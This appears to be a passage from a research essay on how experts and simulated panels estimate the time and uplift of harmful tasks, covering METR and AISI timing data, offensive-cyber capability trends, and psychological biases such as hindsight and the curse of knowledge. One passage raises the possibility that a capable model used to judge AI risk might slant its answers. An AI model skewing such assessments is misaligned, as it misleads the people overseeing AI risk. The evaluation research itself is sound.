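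Giving the model five professional identities does little to solve this. In the first round of the ransomware study, answers from different identities on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, while answers from the same identity on different models differed by 4.8. After the models had seen the summary, the gap between identities fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. On the workshop's questions, replacing the security professionals with five identical forecasters changed the average answers by no more than 3 points.

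Such similarity makes a panel's average less reliable. By a standard formula, if the errors of five equally good experts correlate at *r*, their average is as reliable as that of 5/(1 + 4*r*) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 experts. Human experts who trained together and read the same reports also make correlated errors, but the correlation is probably higher in a panel built on one model.

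Jackson and colleagues also see a risk of circularity, since researchers would be using language models to judge how dangerous language models are. A more capable model might even slant its answers. These concerns apply more to uplift than to the pre-AI baseline, because a question about what a beginner could do in 2021 isn't about the model's own abilities. But neither estimate can be checked against known answers, and policymakers may trust a simulated panel less than a human one even if both are equally accurate.

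The workshop report favours comparing several imperfect risk models. It argues that agreement between them should raise confidence, and that agreement on which safeguard works best may matter more than accurate absolute numbers. That is reasonable for choosing between safeguards, but agreement on the order alone is as little use for a baseline as the DHS rankings were.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

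SaferAI splits an attack into stages, asks experts about each one and calculates the total. In a comment on SaferAI's post, a reader named Fabien suggested that it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to the experts in detail and ask them directly how much damage they expect. Fabien argued that multiplying the factors leaves out important reactions, such as criminals attacking more often when attacks become more profitable and companies spending more on defence when their losses grow. An expert who answers the broad question can take these reactions into account.

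Jakub Krys, a co-author of the ransomware study, replied that experts had found narrow questions easier to think about, and that answers to such questions were easier to reconcile. With a broad question, each expert might silently imagine a different attack. Splitting up the risk also shows which factors drive it. Krys supported the detailed approach by citing an elicitation textbook that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996. He acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of model.

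Fabien answered that easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. In SaferAI's method the organisers decide how the parts fit together, so this disagreement doesn't show up in the results, even though no one has resolved it.

Fabien seems to be right on this point. Narrow questions may well make panels more repeatable, but some of that repeatability comes from every panel using the same structure. Participants in the 2026 workshop similarly warned that a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Ten factors form 45 pairs in which the two factors might influence each other, and most current models are built on the assumption that none do.

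Practitioners face the same choice when they estimate a baseline. Adding up the hours for each stage of a task can easily leave out the dead ends and the waiting between stages. A single estimate for the whole task may include them, but it doesn't show how much time was allowed for them. Krys accepted that the benefit of narrow questions might be lost when the answers are combined, and said it would be interesting to compare the two approaches.

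## Professionals' time estimates checked against measured times

Timing people as they do a task tests an estimate better than checking whether two panels agree, since both panels can be wrong. Several research groups have done this with office work, programming and hacking exercises. Nearly all the tasks are lawful or simulated, and most take minutes or hours. The implications for a pre-AI baseline depend on who made the estimates, whether they already knew the solution, and how closely the people timed resembled the person the estimators had in mind.

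### Lawyers, bankers and consultants

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 480 tasks for testing AI agents on investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and a model answer for each, and estimated how long the work would take. Experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks then did 96 of them from scratch.

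For those 96 tasks, the estimates averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times averaged 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high on average. Vidgen and colleagues put the overestimate at 0.45 hours, or 33%. They appear to have compared the 1.37 hours with 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks, including those nobody timed.

The estimates were too high, which is surprising because the estimators had the reference answers. If knowing a solution makes a task look easier, their estimates should have been too low. They may have estimated how long the work would take in a real job, while the experts who did the tasks had every file they needed in one place. The estimators had also written the tasks, and they could see how leading AI models answered and make the tasks harder in response. This may have led them to expect that people would struggle too.

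An error of 24% is small by the standards of uplift estimates, though it would make a true fourfold uplift look almost fivefold. But this is the error of an average, and errors on single tasks can be much larger. For example, if two tasks are each estimated at 1.7 hours but take 0.4 and 2.34 hours, their average time is still 1.37 hours. Someone who needs a baseline for one task needs to know how large the individual errors are.

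### Single estimates of software tasks

The best evidence on individual errors comes from METR, a research non-profit that rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A task's length is the time it takes people. METR pays contractors to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Some tasks have both an estimate and successful timings, with the estimate made first.

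According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of the estimates were within a factor of about 4 of the measured time. For a task estimated at 8 hours, that range is about 2 to 32 hours.

Measured times also vary. About 80% of single successful attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, which METR took to be the geometric mean of the successful times. Some of the error METR attributes to the estimates may therefore come from the timings. If each task had only one timing and METR didn't correct for this, 80% of the estimates would really be within a factor of about 2.5 of the true length, making an estimate about as informative as timing one person doing the task once. The geometric mean of four people's timings would be more accurate, usually within a factor of about 1.65 on METR's figures.

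METR's estimators could use informal test runs and the measured times of similar tasks (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Practitioners usually lack these advantages when they estimate a harmful task. The comparison also covers only tasks that somebody completed. Estimates for harmful tasks are therefore probably less accurate than METR's factor of 4.

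METR also concludes that most of its longest tasks probably take less time than listed. When estimates are noisy, some tasks reach the top of the list because their estimates happen to be too high. Tasks at the bottom are likely to be underestimated for the same reason. Risk assessments often focus on the tasks that experts consider hardest, so the pre-AI estimates for those tasks are likely to be too high even if the panel's estimates are right on average.

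Kwa and colleagues found large underestimates for easy tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source software that contractors had sorted by expected repair time. METR's own contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to repair four faults from the "under 15 minutes" group. Two faults from the "one to four hours" group took them between two and three hours each, as expected.

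Six tasks are too few to establish a pattern. Misjudgement may also explain only part of the error on the easy tasks, because the estimates were for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the software, and METR's contractors hadn't.

That kind of familiarity can matter more than errors of estimation. Kwa and colleagues also gave contractors four problems from METR's own software and compared their times with the maintainers' times. The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so an estimate that was exactly right for the maintainer would have been too low for the contractor by a factor of 16. The contractors were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, so the gap for a novice would presumably be larger.

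### Developers who estimated their own work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested time estimates under favourable conditions. METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before starting each task, and without having seen a solution, the developers forecast how long it would take them with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI, and they reported how long the task took.

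For work done without AI, the forecasts and actual times correlated at 0.59, so the forecasts account for about a third of the variation in actual times. The developers could tell long jobs from short ones moderately well, but the correlation doesn't show whether their forecasts were too high or too low. A developer who always forecast half the true time would still have a perfect correlation. In one example from Becker and colleagues, a developer expected a repair to take an hour without AI and finished it in 24 minutes. The paper's overall figures imply that tasks done without AI took about 1.7 hours each.

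The developers did worse at judging how much AI changed their speed. The table converts each answer into an uplift ratio.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' recollection after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
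| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers' forecasts overstated the uplift by a factor of about 1.6. The slowdown is weak evidence about today's much stronger AI tools, but the mistaken recollection is still relevant. Even after many hours of work with and without AI, the developers believed it had made them faster when it had made them slower.

The results don't show whether the developers were wrong mainly about the work with AI or the work without it. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so to judge AI's effect they had to imagine doing the same task the other way. A penetration tester who now works with AI every day faces a similar problem when asked how long a job would have taken in 2021. The tester may remember 2021 well enough, but has no record of doing this particular job without AI.

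### Timed security tasks

Security work is closer to the harmful tasks that matter for uplift, but researchers have checked fewer estimates of how long it takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on tasks in which they must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that experts were timed doing over a third of these tasks. The lengths of the others are expert estimates, which AISI warns could be too high or too low. It doesn't compare the estimates with the measured times.

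Long tasks cost the most to time, so researchers rely on estimates for them and have few measured times to check those estimates against. The longest AISI task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has few timings for those six. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the number of software tasks that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured times fell from six to five. A METR researcher has said the organisation spent more than $150,000 on timing people for its original set of tasks.

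Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, ran a larger study with security professionals in 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that it covered 291 tasks and involved ten professionals. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to the participants' skills and asked for "real-world time data". A summary in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* mentions both records of completed tasks and time estimates that the ten professionals had calibrated. The task lengths therefore seem to combine measurement and judgement. Neither summary reports how far the measured and estimated times differed, which would show how well security professionals estimate.

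An earlier study by Lyptus's founder, Sean Peters, gives some idea of how much the source of human times can matter. In mid-2025, Peters estimated that the best AI models had a 50% chance of completing security tasks that take a person 6 minutes. The human times in that study relied heavily on AI help instead of professionals, according to a later update, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025). The 2026 study found that the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours, and that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

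Working back eight months from three hours at that rate gives about 70 minutes for mid-2025 models, more than ten times Peters's original figure. Peters has accepted that the first study's human times may have been much too short, partly because they relied on the fastest times from competitions. But better human times can't explain the whole difference, because the first study also gave each model only one attempt at a task, and the two studies used different sets of tasks.

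### Why the fastest solve isn't a typical time

Organisers of security competitions often record when the first team solves each exercise. Researchers like these records because they are free and come from real attempts. The human times for Cybench, the set of exercises in SaferAI's workshop, are first-solve times. In a discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), a reader objected that such a time belongs to the fastest team, while a baseline needs the time a typical expert would take. Peters agreed and added that these times had been the main reference point for estimating the other competition tasks in the study.

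The gap between the fastest and median times grows with the number of competitors. If teams' times vary as much as METR found for individual contractors, and every team eventually solves the exercise, the fastest of ten teams would typically need about a third of the median team's time, and the fastest of 100 about a seventh. The fastest time on the hardest exercise in SaferAI's workshop was 330 minutes, which would imply about 37 hours for the median of 100 teams. Competitors probably differ more in skill than METR's contractors do, so the real gap could be wider.

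Other features of competitions distort the recorded time in both directions. Five people who solve an exercise together in an hour may have put in five hours of work, so the recorded time understates the effort. It overstates the effort if the team spent the first three hours on other exercises, as may also happen. No single correction factor can turn a fastest time into a typical one, but using a fastest time as the pre-AI baseline usually makes AI look less helpful than it is.

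### How measured times can mislead

METR timed about 460 attempts at its main software tasks and used 286 of them, all successful. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. They excluded failures because some contractors lacked the right expertise and others gave up for reasons that had little to do with the task. The pay scheme also encouraged people to abandon a difficult task if they could earn more on another. The bias is greatest for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed.

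*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a hypothetical example of how large the bias can be. Contractors mostly had to stop after eight hours. If the time people need is spread evenly between 1 and 10 hours for one task and between 1 and 100 hours for another, those who finish within eight hours will average the same time on both, a geometric mean of about 4 hours. But 78% of people would finish the first task in time, and only 7% would finish the second. A measured time is therefore of little use as a baseline without the share of people who succeeded.

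One remedy is to count an unsuccessful eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours. METR notes that this would increase its task lengths. It would also be wrong in some cases, because a person who has misunderstood the task might never finish it.

A professional's estimate could look accurate or inaccurate depending on how researchers average the measured times. METR uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary mean does. Using the ordinary mean would make its measured times about 25% longer, a difference about as large as the professionals' error in APEX-Agents.

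Pay can make times longer or shorter. METR's contractors got bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others, while the developers in Becker's trial earned $150 an hour, which gave them no financial reason to hurry. The task contributor describes a stronger incentive to report long times. The contributor and a tester the contributor had recruited both earned more if the tester reported more hours, and METR's estimate relied mainly on that report because nobody had completed the task under timed conditions. The contributor is confident that both were honest, but points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard version.

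These problems affect METR's conclusions about AI less than they affect a baseline. When the contributor left out all the tasks with estimated lengths, the growth trend for AI models hardly changed. METR measures progress across tasks that range from seconds to many hours, so errors of a factor of two or three have little effect on the trend. The same errors would directly distort an estimate of how much AI helped with one particular task.

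The people timed on the tasks also differ from those whose effort matters. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the measured times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the contractors it timed know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An attacker wouldn't need to do either, but would have to work out what needed doing.

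Competition results show how much skill affects how long a task takes. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the times of people at different skill levels on five exercises.

| Exercise | Beginners | Intermediate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 3.0 hours | 1.69 hours | 0.62 hours |
| Nokia | 5.12 hours | 1.67 hours | 1.0 hour |

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* gives no beginner's time for the other three exercises. Times varied widely within a group. On the Nokia exercise, the beginners' standard deviation was 6.89 hours, larger than their average, so a few very slow people probably account for much of the spread. A practitioner who estimated two hours for "a beginner" could be close for one beginner and wrong by a factor of five for another.

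### From tasks of hours to projects of months

The experts in the Google survey estimated that some stages of an attack would take months of work, and a project to make a biological weapon could take even longer. None of the timed tasks is nearly that long. METR says its measurements of AI models above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the developers in Becker's trial had to split up any work that would take more than two hours.

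Even a realistic test usually has to be short. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes an experiment in which professionals tested a working organisation's network for up to 10 hours each, though most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The organisation's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The experiment therefore can't show how long the professionals would have needed against defenders who were trying to stop them.

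If the estimate for each short task is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, the errors only partly cancel out over a long project, and the total estimate comes out too low. Suppose two tasks each have an estimate of 10 hours, and one takes four times as long and the other a quarter as long. Together they take 42.5 hours instead of 20, because the slow task adds 30 hours and the quick one saves only 7.5. If the actual times of many tasks varied around their estimates as widely as METR's figures suggest, the whole project would take about 1.7 times the sum of the estimates.

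This calculation assumes that the estimator has listed every task. People tend to underestimate long projects, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, sometimes by leaving out work that nobody foresaw. Such omissions are likely in tasks that meet METR's definition of a long task. METR's example of a truly long task is repairing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An expert can't list those problems in advance, and an early error can affect everything that follows. By contrast, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

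Long projects also involve work that the timed tasks leave out. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most projects that last for months require people to work together. The organisers of a harmful project would also have to recruit people, keep the work secret and decide whether to continue after a failure. An expert who estimates individual technical tasks well may have little experience of any of this.

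The errors on short tasks are therefore best treated as a minimum for long ones. If an estimate of a few hours can easily be wrong by a factor of 4, an estimate of 100 working days for an unfamiliar project should allow for at least 25 to 400 days. That range covers only people who finish, so an estimate of a novice's baseline should also include the chance that the novice never finishes.

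## Experiments on hindsight and on how experts judge beginners

Timing people as they do a task shows how far off an estimate was, but seldom shows why. Psychologists have studied several likely causes, mostly with students and mostly on questions unrelated to harmful tasks. Some of the errors they found would make a past task look easier than it was, which would make AI seem to add less than it does, while others would make the task look harder.

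### Judging a task after seeing the solution

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that established hindsight bias. Students at two Israeli universities read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group didn't learn the outcome. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had happened, so three of them got false information. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

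Students who didn't know how the war ended gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who had read that an outcome happened rated it as more probable than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

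Doubling the estimated odds of success without AI would lower the estimated uplift. Suppose a beginner's true chance of completing a task was 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds to 2 to 9 raises the chance to 18%. If the beginner's chance with AI is 50%, the uplift falls from fivefold to 2.75-fold. Fischhoff found that the bias was stronger for less likely outcomes. But even the least likely one had an average estimate of about 6%, so it is unclear how the bias affects chances of one in a thousand.

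Part of the shift might be reasonable. Learning that a small army beat a large one teaches something about such wars, and learning that an attack succeeded shows at least that it was possible. Fischhoff concedes this, but two further experiments weaken this defence. In one, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without knowing the outcome. The average shift was still 9.2 points in the first and 8.7 in the second, not significantly less than the original 10.8. The second experiment resembles a baseline question, because a practitioner who has read how an attack worked must imagine the position of someone who hasn't.

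The outcome students believed also affected which facts they thought had mattered. Those who believed the British had won thought the most important fact in the account was that British officers learned caution only after defeats, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it much less important. Similarly, the one clue that led to a successful attack may stand out to someone reading about it afterwards, even though the attacker had to find it among many that led nowhere. Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which can obscure the places where someone starting at the entrance would get lost.

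Fischhoff's students, however, estimated probabilities, not how long a task took or how much skill it needed. Two other experiments tested something closer to difficulty. In one, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues asked people to decide whether blurred photographs contained humans. People who saw the unblurred photographs then estimated what share of the first group had answered correctly, and their estimates showed hindsight bias. That question has the same form as "What share of beginners would succeed?", though it concerns eyesight rather than skill.

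An invention qualifies for a patent only if it would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports an experiment in which hindsight distorted decisions about obviousness more than it distorted other legal judgements. These decisions are probably the best analogy for estimates of a pre-AI baseline, since both require someone who knows the solution to judge how hard it was for an imaginary person with a stated level of skill. But "obvious" is a yes-or-no verdict, so a large change in the share of people who give it can't be converted into hours.

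### How large the hindsight effect is

Across many studies, hindsight bias is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, a random person who knows the outcome would rate it more likely than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing the outcome made no difference.

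Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for "almanac" questions about general facts, such as the distance between two cities. A practitioner who assesses a past attack is working from a case history, so the average of 0.39 may be somewhat too high for such assessments. The average may also be too high because only 12 of the 95 studies were unpublished, and researchers are less likely to publish when they find no effect.

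Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 people, and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The third replication, by Pinto (2024), also failed. Both failed replications added questions about depressive symptoms, so they may come from related projects and be weaker evidence than two independent failures.

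Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people who knew the result of a study's first trial judged how likely later trials were to match it. With 608 people, they found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. This matters to anyone who uses one famous attack as evidence of what the next attacker could do, because a single success may make further successes look more likely than they are.

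These results make it likely that hindsight lowers practitioners' estimates of difficulty, but they don't show how much to correct for it. The effect was five times as large in one close replication as in another, and neither involved practitioners or hours of work.

### Warnings, alternative explanations and experience

Warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little. Mandel found that jury instructions that described the bias and warned against it didn't reduce it. One exception is *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), in which people rated an offender's risk of reoffending from a written case. Making novices aware of the bias reduced it.

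In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) single out one remedy as consistently effective, which is to ask people to explain how things could have turned out differently. In a 1988 study they describe, physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than the others, but still showed some. Roese and Vohs recommend asking for two or three alternatives at most, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable.

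Guilbault and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion, because the studies in their analysis that tried to reduce hindsight bias found no less of it than the others did. The two reviews don't necessarily contradict each other. An average over every kind of remedy can obscure the effect of one that works, and researchers may have tried remedies mainly where they expected a strong bias. Asking a panel for alternatives probably reduces its hindsight bias but doesn't remove it.

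Whether professional experience protects people from hindsight bias is also unsettled. Roese and Vohs report that the 1991 analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no link. Weber and colleagues found hindsight bias in their 52 novices but not in their 49 forensic professionals. But they split the participants among three conditions, so each condition had about 16 professionals if the groups were equal. A comparison of two groups that small would detect an effect of average size less than one time in five. The seniority of the experts in the Google DeepMind survey therefore does not guarantee that they avoided the bias.

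### Memories of work without AI

Practitioners who have used AI at work every day for three years may also no longer remember clearly how long the same work took before they had it. This differs from ordinary hindsight bias, since they may never have seen a solution to the task they are asked about, but it could distort any estimate that relies on memories of work in 2021.

People's memories of their predictions do shift in this way. Fischhoff describes a study he ran with Ruth Beyth, in which people estimated the chances of various events just before US president Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't. Roese and Vohs attribute such errors mainly to people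 folding new information into what they already know, which makes it hard to recover what they thought before.

METR's developer trial is only a partial test of whether the same problem occurs with AI, because the developers misremembered AI's overall effect on their speed. A direct test would compare times recorded before people started using AI with what the same people remembered later. Neither the Nixon study nor METR's trial made this comparison, so the effect on pre-AI estimates remains a conjecture.

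The direction of the error is uncertain too. A programmer who has forgotten the afternoons spent searching through documentation would give too low an estimate. One who recently had to work without AI for the first time in a long while, and found it slow and irritating, might give too high an estimate. That estimate could even be accurate for unaided work today but too high for 2021, if the programmer's unaided skills have faded since then.

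### How much an expert's own knowledge gets in the way

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested how accurately well-informed people predict the judgements of less informed people. They asked 51 business students at the Wharton School to forecast the 1980 earnings of eight companies from reports that ended in 1979. Students at the University of Chicago then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in and guessed the first group's average forecast for each company, earning a dollar for each guess within 10% of it.

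The researchers scored each guess with an index:

(guess − uninformed forecast) / (actual earnings − uninformed forecast)

A score of 0 means the informed person ignored the extra knowledge, and a score of 1 means they assumed everyone else had it too. If the uninformed students forecast $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00, an informed student's guess of $3.40 scores 0.4. Scores averaged above zero, even though the students had money at stake. Other Chicago students, who didn't know the actual earnings, guessed the first group's forecasts with no consistent error. The bias therefore came from knowing the answer, not from a general difficulty in guessing what others think.

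By rough analogy, an expert with an index of 0.5 would underestimate how long a task takes a beginner. If the task takes a beginner 200 hours and the expert 20, the expert would put the beginner's time at 110 hours, halfway between the two. If the beginner needs 50 hours with AI, the true uplift is fourfold, but the uplift calculated from the expert's baseline is 2.2-fold. The analogy assumes that experts start from their own working time, just as the students started from the known earnings. The experiment didn't test that assumption.

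Thirteen of the Chicago students learned the correct answer after every guess, but their bias was no smaller than that of the 19 who didn't. Trading was more effective. Wharton students, who also knew the actual earnings, traded in two markets of nine people each, using assets that paid out the first group's average forecast. Their judgements were about half as biased as those of people working alone, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. In the example above, halving the index to 0.25 would raise the estimate from 110 hours to 155. Panels of practitioners discuss their estimates but don't trade on them, so they may not get this benefit.

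The gap can be far wider when the task involves a skill. In an unpublished 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, which Bernstein and Wilson describe, some people tapped the rhythm of a familiar song and others tried to name it. In the figures usually quoted, the tappers expected the listeners to succeed about half the time, but they succeeded only 2.5% of the time, a twentyfold overestimate. A tapper hears the melody in their head and can't easily imagine the taps without it. Still, one striking result from an unpublished study is a poor guide to how large the error usually is.

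*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* describes four experiments in which people studied the answers to trivia questions and estimated, over several rounds, what percentage of novices would know each one. As they learned the answers, they also got worse at judging which questions novices would find hard. People who find a question hard can take that as a clue that others will too, but they lose this clue once the answer comes easily. A practitioner with twenty years' experience may no longer have it for most of the tasks in their job.

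### Predicting how long a beginner will take

A blog post by OpenSesame, a seller of online training courses, describes the most relevant experiment, which Pamela Hinds ran in 1999. Hinds asked people to predict how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn simple tasks such as saving a voicemail message. Experts underestimated the time, and the more expert they were, the more they underestimated it.

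Hinds then tried two ways to correct the predictions. Some experts first recalled how they had learned to use a phone themselves, and others received a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither method made the predictions more accurate. The experts had divided the task into the same number of steps as the beginners did, so they hadn't simply forgotten a step. They misjudged how hard each step would be to learn. This is discouraging for panels that split a task into stages to help experts judge each one better, because a complete list of stages wouldn't correct misjudgments of how hard each stage is.

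The experiment differs from a harmful task in that learning to use voicemail takes minutes, the beginners had detailed instructions, and nearly anyone can do it in the end. An expert's error could be larger for a task that takes months, but the expert would also have more occasions to remember that beginners fail. The virologists who expected too much of novices in the 2025 laboratory trial erred in the same direction as the experts Hinds studied, on a task much closer to a harmful one.

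Experts may also overestimate how well they could pass on their knowledge. *The Curse of Expertise* reports that people with more expertise in a subject were more confident that they could explain it, but were surprised by how little they understood once they had given a full explanation. Better-educated people judged themselves accurately on generally familiar topics, but not on topics from their own college major. A practitioner who says that a beginner could do a job with "a few pages of instructions" may therefore underestimate the skill barrier by picturing instructions that nobody, including the practitioner, could easily write.

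Asking beginners instead could produce the opposite error. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, ran six experiments on products that take skill to use. After a first try, people expected to improve more slowly than they did, because they didn't realise how soon practice would make the actions automatic. Someone who has just had a frustrating first day in a laboratory might therefore overestimate how hard a task is. They would also know little about the later stages of the project, which they haven't reached.

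### What "expertise inflation" covers

A common idea in debates about AI risk is that professionals overstate how much skill their work requires, which is sometimes called expertise inflation. The term is not established in psychology, and it covers at least three separate claims, some much better supported than others.

One claim is that professionals generalise from their own long training. A virologist who spent eight years qualifying may assume that anyone attempting a related task needs most of that training, even if the task uses only a small part of it. The best support comes from research on teachers. In 2003 the education researchers Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino studied 48 trainee teachers and found that those with more advanced mathematics training were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve algebra word problems. But many pupils who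 struggled with equations could solve the word problems by informal methods. Nathan and Petrosino called this misjudgement an "expert blind spot".

The blind spot is usually grouped with the curse of knowledge, which makes experts underestimate difficulty, but it can also make them overestimate it. The trainee teachers found equations easy and so underestimated how hard they were for pupils. They also assumed the formal method was the only one. Someone who does the same with a harmful task will overlook cruder ways to do it and overestimate the skill required. Jia and colleagues make a similar argument about the simplest route to biological misuse. The evidence from algebra makes their argument more plausible but can't settle it.

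A second claim, that professionals gain status when their work looks difficult, is a plausible conjecture about motives. An expert who has spent a career on a technique has little reason to call it simple. But professionals could just as easily have motives to understate difficulty, so nobody can infer the direction of the bias from the profession alone. A security consultant sells more protection if attacks look easy, and a researcher who wants stricter controls on biology may prefer to stress how little skill misuse requires.

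The third claim is that professionals picture the task done to professional standards when a crude result would be enough. A software engineer estimating how long a program takes to write may include testing, documentation and a colleague's review, all of which someone who needs the program to run once can skip. This mistake may explain why the professionals in Vidgen and colleagues' study overestimated the time for office tasks. Other explanations fit equally well, so this claim is also a conjecture. A researcher could test it by telling one group of experts what quality is required and not telling another.

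A more precise question might help if professionals only have the wrong standard in mind, but it may make no difference if they don't see that another route exists.

### Optimistic plans, supplied figures and willing participants

In the best-known demonstration of the planning fallacy, published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average and took 56. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

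The same error in a baseline would make a task look about 40% shorter than it was. But practitioners usually estimate other people's work, and the bias may not affect those estimates. Roy (2014) discusses the idea that being involved in a task causes the bias, because people concentrate on the work in front of them and ignore how long similar tasks took before. If so, people who do a task should be more biased than people who watch. Buehler and colleagues did find that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. In another of their experiments, the bias disappeared when people had to relate their past experience to the prediction.

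A practitioner asked how long a job "would take you" is therefore more prone to the planning fallacy than one asked how long it would take a stranger. But an expert may estimate the stranger's time by imagining doing the job personally and then adding time for the stranger's inexperience. In that case, the planning fallacy could affect the first step, in addition to the curse of knowledge in the second.

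*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Fischhoff suggests that hindsight bias may be a form of anchoring, in which people start from certainty, because the event did happen, and adjust too little.

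Organisers of panels on AI risk often supply a figure, as SaferAI did with the baseline in its workshop. Unlike a number from a wheel, such a figure carries information, so experts who stay near it aren't necessarily making a mistake. But their answers don't show whether they agreed with the figure or adjusted too little from it. A private first round keeps experts from being influenced by one another's numbers, but not by a number in the question. Estimates move towards the supplied figure, so they can be biased upwards or downwards.

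A panel's estimate depends partly on who agrees to join. Most of the experts SaferAI approached for its ransomware study didn't take part, and they may differ from the nine who did. Suppose half of a profession thinks a task takes a beginner 100 hours and the other half thinks it takes 300. If the first half is twice as likely to accept an invitation, the panel's expected average is 167 hours instead of 200. People who worry about AI may be more willing to join, and the most skilled practitioners may be too busy or bound by secrecy, but we can only guess how either group's baseline estimates would differ.

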